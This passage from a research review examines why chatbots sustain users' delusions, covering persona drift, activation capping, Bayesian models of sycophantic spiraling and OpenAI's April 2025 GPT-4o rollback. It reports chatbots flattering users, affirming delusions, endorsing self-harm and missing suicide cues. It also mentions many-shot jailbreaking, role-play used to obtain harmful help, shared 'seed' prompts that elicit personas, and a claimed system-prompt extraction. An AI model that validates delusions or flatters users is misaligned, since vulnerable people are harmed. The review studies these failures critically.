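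Other experiments suggest that conversation history does matter, partly through the model's own replies. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), researchers gave a model impossible puzzles and repeatedly told it that it had failed, and its replies expressed more and more frustration. When they replaced its earlier replies with a note saying these had been omitted, but kept the negative feedback, its expressed frustration rose far less. The experiments on delusional histories lacked a similar comparison, because no one removed the chatbot's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages. A chatbot's imitation of its own earlier replies could sustain both frustration over puzzles and professions of love, though the two are very different.

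*Lost in Delusion* (2026) reports a related pattern in conversations with delusional users. The longer a model had accepted the user's premise, the weaker its safety responses were when the conversation later turned to harm (r = −0.44). With users who were distressed but not delusional, the correlation was weakly positive (r = 0.26). Accepting a sad person's account of their day may do no harm because it doesn't commit the model to a false story, as accepting a delusional premise does. These are only correlations, and some conversations may have been harder to handle from the start.

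Drift can also appear early and then stay much the same. *ContextEcho* compared long programming sessions with meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. After a real session, a model that would normally deny having preferences might name Python as its favourite programming language. In a session of 1,242 turns, the gap between the real session and the filler was already there at the earliest point measured, and it didn't grow steadily afterwards. Coding conversations barely moved the models in *The Assistant Axis*, but that experiment recorded activations while the models were helping with code, whereas *ContextEcho* interrupted the coding to ask personal questions. A coding session may make a model looser in manner, but this may not show until someone asks the model about itself.

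### From drift to harmful replies

A model far from its default can still be harmless, so the team tested whether distance from the default predicts harm. They gave each model an opening message that assigned one of the 275 roles and asked a harmless question. A second message then asked for help with something harmful, such as a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the default assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring these gives the share of the variation in harm that the first reply's position accounted for, roughly 15 to 27%.

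How harmful a model's replies are also depends largely on which character it is playing. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the default assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Models that stayed close to the assistant persona rarely gave harmful replies. Moving away from it therefore seems to make harm possible but not certain. The test used assigned roles and requests for dangerous help, so it provides little evidence about a model that gradually starts flattering a lonely user.

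### Activation capping

Ordinary steering adds the same push to every activation, whether or not the model has drifted. The team wanted to intervene only when the projection fell too low, so they developed activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

τ is a threshold that the team chooses in advance. Despite its name, the cap works as a floor on the projection. In the invented two-dimensional model, suppose that τ is 5. The activation (1, 3) has a projection of 3, which is 2 below the floor, so the formula adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to give (2.2, 4.6), which has a projection of 5. The activation (3, 5.5) already has a projection of 6.2, so the formula leaves it unchanged. In both cases, the part of the activation at right angles to v stays the same, which preserves most of the information about the conversation.

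The team set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of projections across 912,000 replies, some in the default persona and some in other roles. Capping a single layer had too little effect, so they capped eight neighbouring layers of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% according to the paper, or by roughly half according to Anthropic's summary of it, on tests that use role-play to obtain harmful help. It caused no overall loss of ability on other tests.

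### Three conversations with and without capping

The team also examined conversations that resemble the harmful ones in the chat logs. In one, the projection fell as a user kept rejecting Qwen's cautious answers about AI consciousness. When the user said family members were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality," and later called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the team reran the conversation with the same user messages and capping switched on, Qwen treated the question of consciousness more carefully and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

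In another conversation, a user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen presented itself as a companion who would always be there, supported the user's plan to live off-grid, and missed a possible reference to suicide. With capping, it still offered comfort but encouraged the user to connect with other people.

In the third conversation, the user was growing attached to Llama. Llama at first described its purpose as giving assistance, but later told the user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before." When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea. The capped version identified the user's words as a sign of serious distress and suggested seeking support from others.

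These examples are striking, but there are only three, and the team selected them. The team also used them to validate its capping settings, so they illustrate the method more than they test it. Capping was on from the first message, so later replies were affected both by the capping itself and by the more sober conversation that preceded them. Capping only the last reply of the original conversation would have shown whether the method can rescue a conversation that has already gone wrong.

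### Does capping show that drift causes the harm?

Capping is an intervention, so it provides better evidence than a correlation. The replies changed while the user's messages stayed the same, so activity along the axis does affect whether a model endorses a delusion. But movement along the axis may not have caused the harm in the first place, because capping could also reduce harm that had another cause.

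The difficulty arises because the axis is the difference between the default assistant and the average role, so it contains everything that distinguishes the two. Traits at the assistant end include "transparent" and "grounded", and those at the other end include "enigmatic" and "dramatic". Pushing any model towards groundedness would probably make it slower to endorse a delusion, even if the model had never drifted. The level of the floor adds to the doubt because it is about the average projection of the default assistant. Some ordinary replies probably fall below it, and capping would then make the model more assistant-like than it normally is.

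Two further experiments could narrow this down. Researchers could cap activity on this axis in a model that endorses delusions from the first message, while its projection is still normal. If capping helped as much there, the axis would look like a general control for safe behaviour. They could also steer a model away from the assistant at the start of a chat and have a user state a mild delusion. If the model agreed more often than usual, its position on the axis alone would be enough to cause some of the harm. The evidence so far supports the claim that activity on this axis influences harmful replies, but how much of the harm in long conversations comes from drift along it remains unknown.

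A model's internal assumptions about the user may also matter. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to state what they inferred about a user. For posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, the phrase "seeking validation" appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's answers and 27% of Gemini's. The team then trained probes, simple formulas that estimate such inferences from a model's activations, and used the resulting directions in activation space to reduce sycophancy. In a separate survey, people wanted objective information more often when asking an AI a question than when asking a person the same question. A model that has learned from human conversation may therefore offer reassurance that the user didn't want.

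A chatbot could agree more without any change of persona if a long emotional conversation strengthens its inference that the user wants comfort. The name given to a direction, including "Assistant", is only a guess about what the direction does. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, most directions affected sycophancy as expected, but the one for "the user wants objectivity" had the opposite of the expected effect.

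### Do the findings hold in other models and languages?

*The Assistant Axis* studied open models of moderate size that weren't trained for extended reasoning. The harmful logs mostly came from GPT-4o, whose activations outside researchers can't inspect. Later studies have repeated parts of the work, but mainly on the same models or smaller ones.

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis in Qwen 3 32B using 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original, so the measurement doesn't depend on the full list of roles. They then translated the prompts and built an axis for each of 30 other languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and tended to be lower in languages with less text on the web.

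Of the 31 languages, English was the only one in which the default assistant lay above the English floor, so a cap set for English would alter the model's normal state in the other 30. The default also lay further from the English assistant end in languages with less text. Users of those languages may start closer to a role-playing persona, though Yoo and colleagues did not test whether this makes delusional conversations more likely.

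Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used a different tool, a sparse autoencoder, on Gemma 3 4B and checked their main findings on Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a set of about 65,000 in this case. Each feature is a direction that often has a recognisable meaning. The team compared replies in the default persona with replies in four assigned roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with stories.

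Researchers found two features that distinguish speaking as a character from describing one, and they named the state of speaking as a character "Immersive Simulation Mode". One of the features was active in every story and most role-play, but in only 4.3% of Gemma's default replies. That rate rose to 23% when users expressed stress and 16% when they expressed anger, although none had asked for role-play. Some of these replies became theatrical and included stage directions. Suppressing the features restored the usual manner. Gemma entered this state at once, while Llama drifted into it over several turns, so whether persona drift is sudden or gradual may depend on the model.

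Danilov and colleagues also found that the model kept much of its assistant behaviour in the assigned roles. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of replies, both in the default persona and in all four roles. A chatbot whose persona drifts may therefore keep its trained habit of validating users while losing its detachment. That combination would be conducive to a delusional spiral, although the team tested short emotional messages, not delusions.

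### An underspecified character

In the essay *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers left the assistant character underspecified. If so, that could explain why the default persona is so easy to dislodge. The model fills the gaps from its training text, which includes what people have written about how language models behave.

In a discussion of the essay *the void*, one reader said that post-training penalises bad replies, but many different characters would give good replies during training. Those characters might behave differently in situations that training never covered, such as the third week of a conversation about awakening. Another reader, evhub, agreed with almost all of the essay but questioned how much it matters that people write about future AI systems misbehaving.

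Experiments on base models, which have had only pretraining, support the view that some of the assistant's character comes from human roles the model knew before it was trained as a chatbot. *The Assistant Axis* reports that when these models were steered towards the assistant end of the axis, they completed sentences such as "My job is to" more often with descriptions of therapists, consultants and similar helpers, and less often with descriptions of people with a religious or spiritual purpose. The assistant's default character also differs by model. Gemma's was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, while Llama's was closer to supportive and diplomatic.

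The argument fits drift in conversations about the nature of AI better than drift in emotional ones. Therapists are among the characters at the assistant end, so a model could respond to a user's distress by acting more like a therapist and stay close to its default. In the case studies, however, Qwen and Llama behaved more like an intimate friend or lover. Perhaps the user's tone elicits those characters more strongly, but the experiments don't test this.

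### Where a drifting persona ends up

Drift may be towards particular kinds of conversation rather than random. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes 20-turn debates between language models on 20 controversial topics. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many different starting points. The researchers looked for attractors in embeddings of the replies, not in the models' activations.

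When two copies of the same model debated, their replies began in much the same region as those of other models, then moved to a region characteristic of that model. For each model, the distance from its final replies to those of the nearest other model was between 1.50 and 4.08 times the spread among its own final replies. A ratio above 1 means that the model has its own endpoint. The pattern remained when the copies discussed a topic without taking sides.

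Anthropic reported a more extreme case in 2025, in conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. In over 90% of their open-ended conversations, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to sparse, symbolic messages, a pattern Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy responds with slightly more enthusiasm than the other showed, so a small bias grows with every exchange.

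When different models debated, Claude Haiku changed relatively little and its partners moved towards its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced by its partners. Human users have different habits from models and can change the subject or stop replying, so the endpoints of these conversations between models may not appear in ordinary chats. They are more likely to matter when the user welcomes whatever the chatbot says and replies in kind, much as a second copy of the model would.

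## Does the chatbot lead the user or follow?

A user may bring a delusion to a chatbot that merely echoes it, or the chatbot may strengthen ideas that would otherwise have faded. Psychiatrists have seen something like the first case with radio and television, which have supplied the content of many delusions without necessarily causing them. Some viewers, for example, have believed that a newsreader was sending them private messages. Unlike a broadcast, though, a chatbot's reply depends on what the user has just written.

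### Feedback-loop theories

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that the chatbot's tendencies and the user's have to be considered together. They describe a feedback loop, which they call "bidirectional belief amplification", and compare it to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The loop starts when a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot confirms it. People give extra weight to information that fits what they already believe, and the chatbot writes in the same fluent, confident prose whether it is right or wrong. The user becomes more certain, and their next message becomes part of the context for the chatbot's next reply.

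The theory also suggests that people with psychosis and people with social anxiety are most at risk. Those with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, so a single reply may sway them more. Those with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, and so see less of the friends who might have contradicted them. Two members of the team work in UK mental health clinics and have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania.

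Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is speculative. For example, there is little direct evidence that people are easier to persuade when they see a chatbot as human-like. In one study they cite, changes in people's answers to general-knowledge questions depended more on how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than on how conscious it seemed.

To show that the loop can occur, the team had GPT-4o-mini play both sides of 300 ten-turn conversations. The simulated users varied in how paranoid they were, and each opened by saying that colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch. The chatbot used one of six conversational styles, ranging from inquisitive to openly reinforcing paranoia. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. After adjusting for each side's own earlier paranoia, paranoia in the user's message predicted paranoia in the chatbot's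 next reply (β = 0.45), and paranoia in the chatbot's reply predicted paranoia in the user's next message (β = 0.37). This is weak evidence about people, because some of the chatbots were instructed to reinforce paranoia and the same model wrote and rated every message.

In June 2026, a paper in the journal *Digital Psychiatry and Neuroscience* proposed a similar process called an "amplification spiral". According to TechNews' *越聊越危險？* (2026), its central idea is that a chatbot in a long exchange may actively enlarge and entrench a user's mistaken beliefs as well as respond to them. Dupré (2026), in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, adds that the paper considers which design features may reinforce the spirals. A mathematical model can work out how much agreement it takes for a belief to escalate out of control, which verbal theories leave open.

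### How agreement can mislead a rational user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built such a model. A user wonders whether vaccines are dangerous. In the model they are safe, but the user starts out thinking that either is equally likely. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. The chance of saying "dangerous" equals the user's current belief that vaccines are dangerous.
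2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each points to danger with probability 60% if vaccines are dangerous and 40% if they are safe.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever evidence best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
4. The user updates the belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

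The number π is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. In the simplest version, the user assumes that π is zero.

Suppose the user says "dangerous" and the chatbot reports evidence of danger. The user's new belief is

P(dangerous | report) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

Each report of danger multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. A second report of danger therefore raises the belief to 69%, and a third raises it to 77%. The user becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by 12.

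An impartial chatbot reports danger 40% of the time whatever the user thinks, so the user's belief tends to move towards the truth. A chatbot that is always sycophantic reports danger as often as the user says "dangerous", which is half the time at first but 77% of the time once the user's belief has reached 77%. A few early rounds that happen to go one way can therefore decide the outcome. The sycophantic chatbot has no aim of persuading the user, but by following them in each round it still shifts their belief over the whole conversation.

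Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became 99% sure of the false claim. The rate was clearly higher at π = 0.1 and reached one half at π = 1. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled some users, but fewer at every π above zero. The feedback between user and chatbot therefore does harm beyond that of the false evidence.

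A sycophantic chatbot can mislead a user even if it reports only true evidence. In the model, each of two pieces of evidence has a 60% chance of pointing to safety. A user who says "dangerous" hears evidence of danger unless both pieces point to safety, so the probability is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. A user who says "safe" hears it only if both pieces point to danger, so the probability is 0.4² = 16%. For an undecided user the average is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. For a user who is 90% convinced of danger, it is 59%. Once that belief passes about 71%, the user hears more evidence of danger than of safety.

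### What the result depends on

The "ideal" user in this first version reasons correctly but starts from a false assumption about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues also modelled an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates π from its replies. Informed users reached 99% confidence in the false claim much less often. They still did so more often than users of an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but the rate fell at higher values, where the agreement became easy to notice. Sycophantic chatbots that selected true facts misled informed users more often than those that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect. Allan Brooks also came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him, but he carried on.

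Three other assumptions matter for real conversations. The first is that the user hears from no one else. If the user also read one impartial report each round, then by the same arithmetic their belief would tend to move towards the truth even if the chatbot were always sycophantic, unless the belief had already passed 60%. This fits Dohnány and colleagues' concern about isolated users.

The modelled user also treats every reply as new evidence. A chatbot that gives the same reassurance in fifty different wordings has provided at most one piece of evidence, and someone who realised this would hardly change their beliefs after the first reply.

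Finally, the simulated user starts out 50% sure of the idea. Few people begin by thinking there is an even chance that they have broken the internet's encryption. A user who gave that idea a chance of one in a thousand would voice it about once in a thousand rounds, and a sycophantic chatbot would spend the other rounds confirming the sensible view. Chandra and colleagues report that a more sceptical starting point makes spirals rarer but does not change how the chatbots compare. Their model is better at explaining how agreement can make an open question seem settled than at explaining where an outlandish idea comes from. In real conversations, it may come from the chatbot.

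### Which side's messages predict the other's?

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for a feedback loop in the logs of the 19 users who reported harm, using a language model's labels of which messages endorsed a delusion. The team's statistical model treats every endorsement as a push towards further endorsements, which fades as the conversation continues. For the user's next message, the equation is

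log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β_CH × z_CH + β_HH × z_HH

Here z_CH is what remains of the pushes from the chatbot's earlier messages, and z_HH is what remains of those from the user's own. Each push shrinks by a factor of e^−λ per turn, so a larger λ means it fades faster. β measures the strength of an influence, and α sets the starting level. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages.

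| Influence | Strength (β) | Turns until half has faded | Average accumulated push (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user's influence on the chatbot is by far the strongest at first, but it fades fast. After three turns, it has fallen from 5.68 to about 0.06, while the chatbot's influence on itself has fallen only from 1.25 to 0.56. Influence that fades slowly also accumulates, because new influence arrives before the old has gone. An accumulated influence of 1.09 roughly triples the odds that a chatbot message endorses a delusion. The accumulated influence of the chatbot's own earlier messages raised the odds more than sevenfold in about a quarter of chatbot messages, while users' own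 earlier messages did the same in only 2.8% of user messages. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps turning after the user sets it in motion.

To test whether the chatbot influenced the user at all, the team refitted the model without that influence. The fit became significantly worse (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom), so the chatbot's messages helped to predict the user's even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. With so many messages, though, even a weak influence would be significant, so the effect sizes in the table are more informative than this test.

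### Why prediction over time is not proof of cause

One series of events "Granger-causes" a second if the first improves predictions of the second beyond what the second's own past allows. The name is misleading, because a falling barometer meets this standard for storms but does not cause them. Mehta and colleagues caution that their result shows dependence over time, which a cause would produce but other things could too.

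The labels record only what people write, and a user can hold a belief long before he states it. For example, a user who already believes that his phone is sending him coded messages might first ask, neutrally, what repeated numbers mean, and state his belief only after the chatbot replies that they are a sign. The chatbot's endorsement would come first and predict his, but it would not have changed what he believed.

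The chatbot's influence on itself is open to a similar doubt. If a user keeps asking about a theory without restating it, an obliging chatbot will keep endorsing it. The user's questions don't count as endorsements, so the statistical model would attribute the chatbot's repeated endorsements to its own earlier replies. Errors in the labels could have the same effect. The labelling model missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters judged to endorse a delusion, and about a third of the user messages it flagged were false positives. It also read the preceding messages when labelling each one, so an endorsement may have affected the labels of later messages.

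Mehta and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's consistency with its own replies does more than sycophancy to sustain delusions. The logs support only the weaker claim that delusional talk tends to persist once the chatbot has joined in. Working out how much of that persistence is due to the chatbot's past replies and how much to the user's continuing interest requires an experiment, with simulated users for ethical reasons.

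### Simulated users with different histories

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the posting histories of real Reddit users. People in one group had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. People in the other group had posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering, and never in the mental health forums. The team matched the groups on how much they posted, their style and their general subject matter. GPT-5-nano then imitated each person, using five of their posts, in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 or a small Llama or Qwen model.

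A classifier scored every message from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. The scores rose steadily in conversations with simulated users from the first group and stayed level or fell with those from the second. The reported average rise was 233% relative to the second group. The increase was greatest for doubts about reality and for compulsive reasoning.

This comparison varies the user rather than the chatbot, so it shows that the same chatbots have different conversations with different users. However, a simulated user might have returned to the same subjects with any chatbot. Some of the comparison conversations also came from existing collections of chats between people and AI. The classifier learned from posts in the two kinds of forum, so it could give a high score to a calm description of feeling unreal that contains no delusion.

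A further experiment provides better evidence that the chatbot contributes. When the chatbot's replies took account of the user's current score, the rise was much smaller. Since the change was to the chatbot, its replies must have affected the direction of the conversations, at least with simulated users.

### The same distress with and without a delusion

*Lost in Delusion* reports the reverse experiment, which keeps the chatbot the same and changes only whether the user is delusional. Researchers drew on 40 real cases to create 30 characters, each with a delusion about a sentient AI, emotional dependence on AI or a spiritual mission. A language model played two versions of each character, one with distress alone and one with the same distress plus the delusion. Both versions began with the same untroubled messages, and over 16 turns the distress grew until the user spoke of self-harm, suicide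 or harming others. Six models played the chatbot.

When the user was delusional, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models did so in 53 to 61%. Every model stayed below 6% in the conversations without a delusion, but this comparison is weak evidence by itself because those users gave the chatbot almost nothing to confirm.

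The figures on help are more informative because both versions of the user needed it. The models recognised distress about equally often in both, but they directed the user to professional or other support up to 4.5 times less often under the delusional framing. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B steered the user towards help after a plain disclosure of self-harm. When the user gave the self-harm a spiritual meaning, the same model described it as meaningful.

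In this sense the weaker models clearly followed the user, because whether they treated a danger as a danger depended on how the user framed it. The simulated users also reacted to the replies, so the difference doesn't show how much came directly from the user's framing and how much from the chatbot having already accepted it.

### Does the model copy its own earlier replies?

A model that endorses a delusion may still be able to criticise it. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) took claims that models had affirmed in conversation and presented them without the rest of the conversation. The models then criticised the claims correctly, so they had not affirmed them out of ignorance.

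Luthra tested a Claude Haiku model, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen with simulated users adapted from Hua's earlier project. Partway through the conversations, Luthra tried three ways of correcting the chatbot: instructing it at the fourth turn to be honest, telling it that its engagement had made the user more confident, and having it assess its own conduct. After each correction, the models openly disagreed with the user. But when the simulated user returned to the original claims, the models began affirming them again within a few turns.

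Some other explanations had little support. Neither stating that the user was a senior figure nor removing the emotional and existential content had a clear effect, though each test used a single model and a small sample. The models were also more critical when the other party was an AI agent than when it was a human.

Luthra favours the explanation that the chatbot continues from its own earlier validating replies, which outweigh one brief correction. Luthra did not test this, and the results fit other explanations too. Presenting a claim in isolation removes the chatbot's past replies, but it also removes the user's messages and anyone who might be disappointed by the answer. The relapses came after the user had started pressing again, so that pressure could have caused them.

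The idea is plausible for reasons outside Luthra's experiment. Nicholls and colleagues point to "many-shot jailbreaking", which defeats a model's safety training by filling its context with examples of forbidden behaviour. More examples make the model more likely to produce the behaviour. A long delusional conversation could supply such examples by accident. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became safer after the team's delusional conversation, so copying is at most a tendency that some models resist. Moore and colleagues adjusted statistically for the share of earlier replies with the same behaviour, but this can't separate the effect of those replies from the effect of the user messages that prompted them.

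Repeated reminders may last better than Luthra's single corrections, as they reduced persona drift in the experiment by Leins and colleagues. *Lost in Delusion* tested a similar method, a new assessment of the user before every reply. The models confirmed delusions less often when the assessment covered whether the user was delusional and came with a recommendation on how to respond, but not when it covered the user's distress instead. Even with the delusion assessment, the models offered help less often than in the conversations without a delusion. A reminder therefore has to address the right problem as well as recur. But even a successful reminder wouldn't show that models copy themselves, because it could work equally well against pressure from the user.

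### Rewriting only the chatbot's side

A direct test would keep every user message word for word and change only the chatbot's past replies. In one version, those replies affirm the delusion, and in the other, they are sober but equally long and friendly. The model then answers the same final message in both. It should endorse the delusion far more often after the affirming replies if it mainly follows its own earlier replies, and about as often in both versions if it mainly follows the user.

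The sober replies would also contain arguments against the delusion, which could help even if the model never copied anything. A third version, with replies that neither endorse nor dispute the claim, would show how much those arguments contribute. A fourth could keep the affirmations but reword them, to check that rewriting alone has no effect.

The user's messages also have to make sense in every version. "Thank you for believing me" would be a strange answer to a chatbot that had just expressed doubt. The 30 daily messages by Sterna and colleagues would work, because the user in them never reacts to the chatbot's replies.

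The same method could show why corrections fade. Researchers would fill the first three turns with either affirming or sober chatbot replies, correct the model at the fourth turn, as Luthra did, and then continue with fixed user messages. If the earlier replies cause the relapse, the correction should last longer when those replies were sober.

If a chatbot has endorsed a delusion in every reply of a long conversation, the rate of fading estimated in Mehta and colleagues' model implies that the latest five replies account for about three quarters of its accumulated influence on itself. Rewriting those five should then help far more than rewriting the first five. If it doesn't, the persistence in the logs probably comes from something else, such as the user's continued interest in the subject.

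## What do changes to real products show?

Companies sometimes change a chatbot for millions of people within a day or two. If harmful behaviour rises or falls soon afterwards, researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment, a comparison they did not arrange. Unlike most laboratory tests, it involves real users and the complete product. But companies seldom change one thing at a time, which makes it hard to tell which change had the effect. ChatGPT, for example, changed in several overlapping ways in the spring of 2025, around the time of Allan Brooks's conversation.

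### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

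In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second account, dated 2 May, described several changes to training, including the new reward based on users' thumbs ratings and changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

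OpenAI calls this an early assessment. To find out which change mattered, the company would have to retrain the model leaving out one change at a time, and neither account reports such a test. The rollback removed all the changes at once. It also followed the new system prompt by less than a day, so any improvement users noticed on Monday could have come from either.

Some people suspected the system prompt from the start. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. But a new prompt can reduce flattery that training caused, so the old prompt may not have been the cause. Outside researchers had little chance to check. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported when the update came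 out that developers could not yet access it through the API, the programming interface that most researchers use.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed the problem

The new model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company required before release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery.

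OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of other users. This kind of experiment can isolate the effect of a product change. The users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI released it based on that result, despite the testers' doubts.

OpenAI usually judges A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and how much people use the product. It had just added the same thumbs ratings to the model's training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would also do well in the test. To catch the flattery, OpenAI would have needed a different measure, such as how often the model corrected a user's false claim.

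### The memory launch two weeks earlier

From 2024, ChatGPT could save individual facts about its users. On 10 April 2025 it also began drawing on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, since updated), though some accounts date this feature to February. Plus and Pro subscribers received it first, but Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* (2025) reports that the launch excluded the UK and the European Economic Area.

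| Date in 2025 | Change to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 27 March | An update to GPT-4o, meant to make it more intuitive and collaborative |
| 10 April | Memory of all past chats for Plus and Pro subscribers in some countries |
| 24–25 April | The GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew |
| 27 April | A new system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| 28–29 April | Return to the previous version of GPT-4o |
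| 3 June | A lighter form of the wider memory for free users |
| 7 August | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, which returns for paying users days later |

OpenAI said that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. It did not describe a test that would have detected one. "Memory" here refers to both the feature launched on 10 April and a training change in the withdrawn update meant to help the model use memory better. The rollback removed the training change but left the feature in place.

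The flattery eased while subscribers still had the wider memory, so memory alone can't explain how extreme it was that weekend. Memory could still have made the update worse, because a slightly too agreeable model can flatter users more specifically when it has details of their hopes and theories. Subscribers with the new feature got both changes within 15 days, so a before-and-after comparison of their chats would mix the effects of the two.

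The uneven launch provides a way to test whether memory made the update more sycophantic. If it did, the jump in sycophancy on 25 April should have been larger for subscribers who had the wider memory than for those who did not. British and American subscribers would make a reasonable comparison, provided the feature had not reached Britain by then. Free users would make a poorer one, because they probably use ChatGPT less and for different things. They also already had saved memories and lacked only the wider chat history (Willison, 2025). OpenAI could probably make this comparison from its own records, but its accounts of the episode don't include one.

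Brooks's long conversation took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, so the replies he received did not come from the version that caused the scandal. The version OpenAI had restored as "more balanced" could evidently still sustain a delusion for three weeks.

### "Spiralism" on Reddit

Users' online posts from that spring offer a different kind of evidence. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes reading through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand, and later mentioned 115 recorded cases. Typically, a user announced in April that their chatbot had "awakened". By May they were posting manifestos under the chatbot's chosen name, and by July the chatbot was writing almost all their comments. The texts repeatedly discussed spirals, recursion and AI consciousness, themes Lopez calls "Spiralism". Lopez thinks that most of these relationships harmed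 the user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, but that psychosis was the exception.

Lopez proposes that the model, memory and the user all matter. The vast majority of the cases began with GPT-4o, although users could often move a persona to another company's model by pasting in a description of it. Some users credited the new memory feature. The people most often affected seemed to be heavy users of cannabis or psychedelics, people with a mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury, and people interested in mysticism. Sexual or romantic role-play did not seem to make a case more likely, though many of the relationships became romantic later.

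Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few from then until March, and a burst at the start of April. The notorious update of 25 April came too late to have caused that burst. So did the memory launch of 10 April, unless OpenAI had been testing the feature widely beforehand. Lopez therefore suspects the GPT-4o update of 27 March, but does not rule memory out, and in a footnote attributes the overlap between psychosis cases and Spiralism to the memory launch.

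This timeline comes from one person's reading of Reddit, without weekly counts that others could check. A post can also appear well after a chatbot's behaviour changed. Lopez cites an estimate that GPT-4o handled 65% of ChatGPT queries, so it would have started many of the cases even if it were no more prone to them than other models.

Selection is an even bigger problem for the claims about users. Lopez searched for people who posted publicly about their chatbots, often in forums set up for the purpose. People who write online about mysticism or drugs may be easier to find. Lopez had no comparison group of equally heavy ChatGPT users, so we can't tell whether those interests raise the risk. Lopez first wrote that most cases were "clearly parasitic", but changed this to a personal impression that they "seem parasitic" after a reader objected that nothing supported the claim.

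The cases are also not independent, because users copied from one another. In the few full transcripts that Lopez found, the user had often begun with a "seed", a prompt written to bring out such a persona and passed around online. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked. Such copying can produce a sudden boom without any change to the product. If each case led to one new case a week (an invented rate), the total would double weekly, from five at the start of March to 80 by the end of the month. That would look like an outbreak to anyone who began counting in April.

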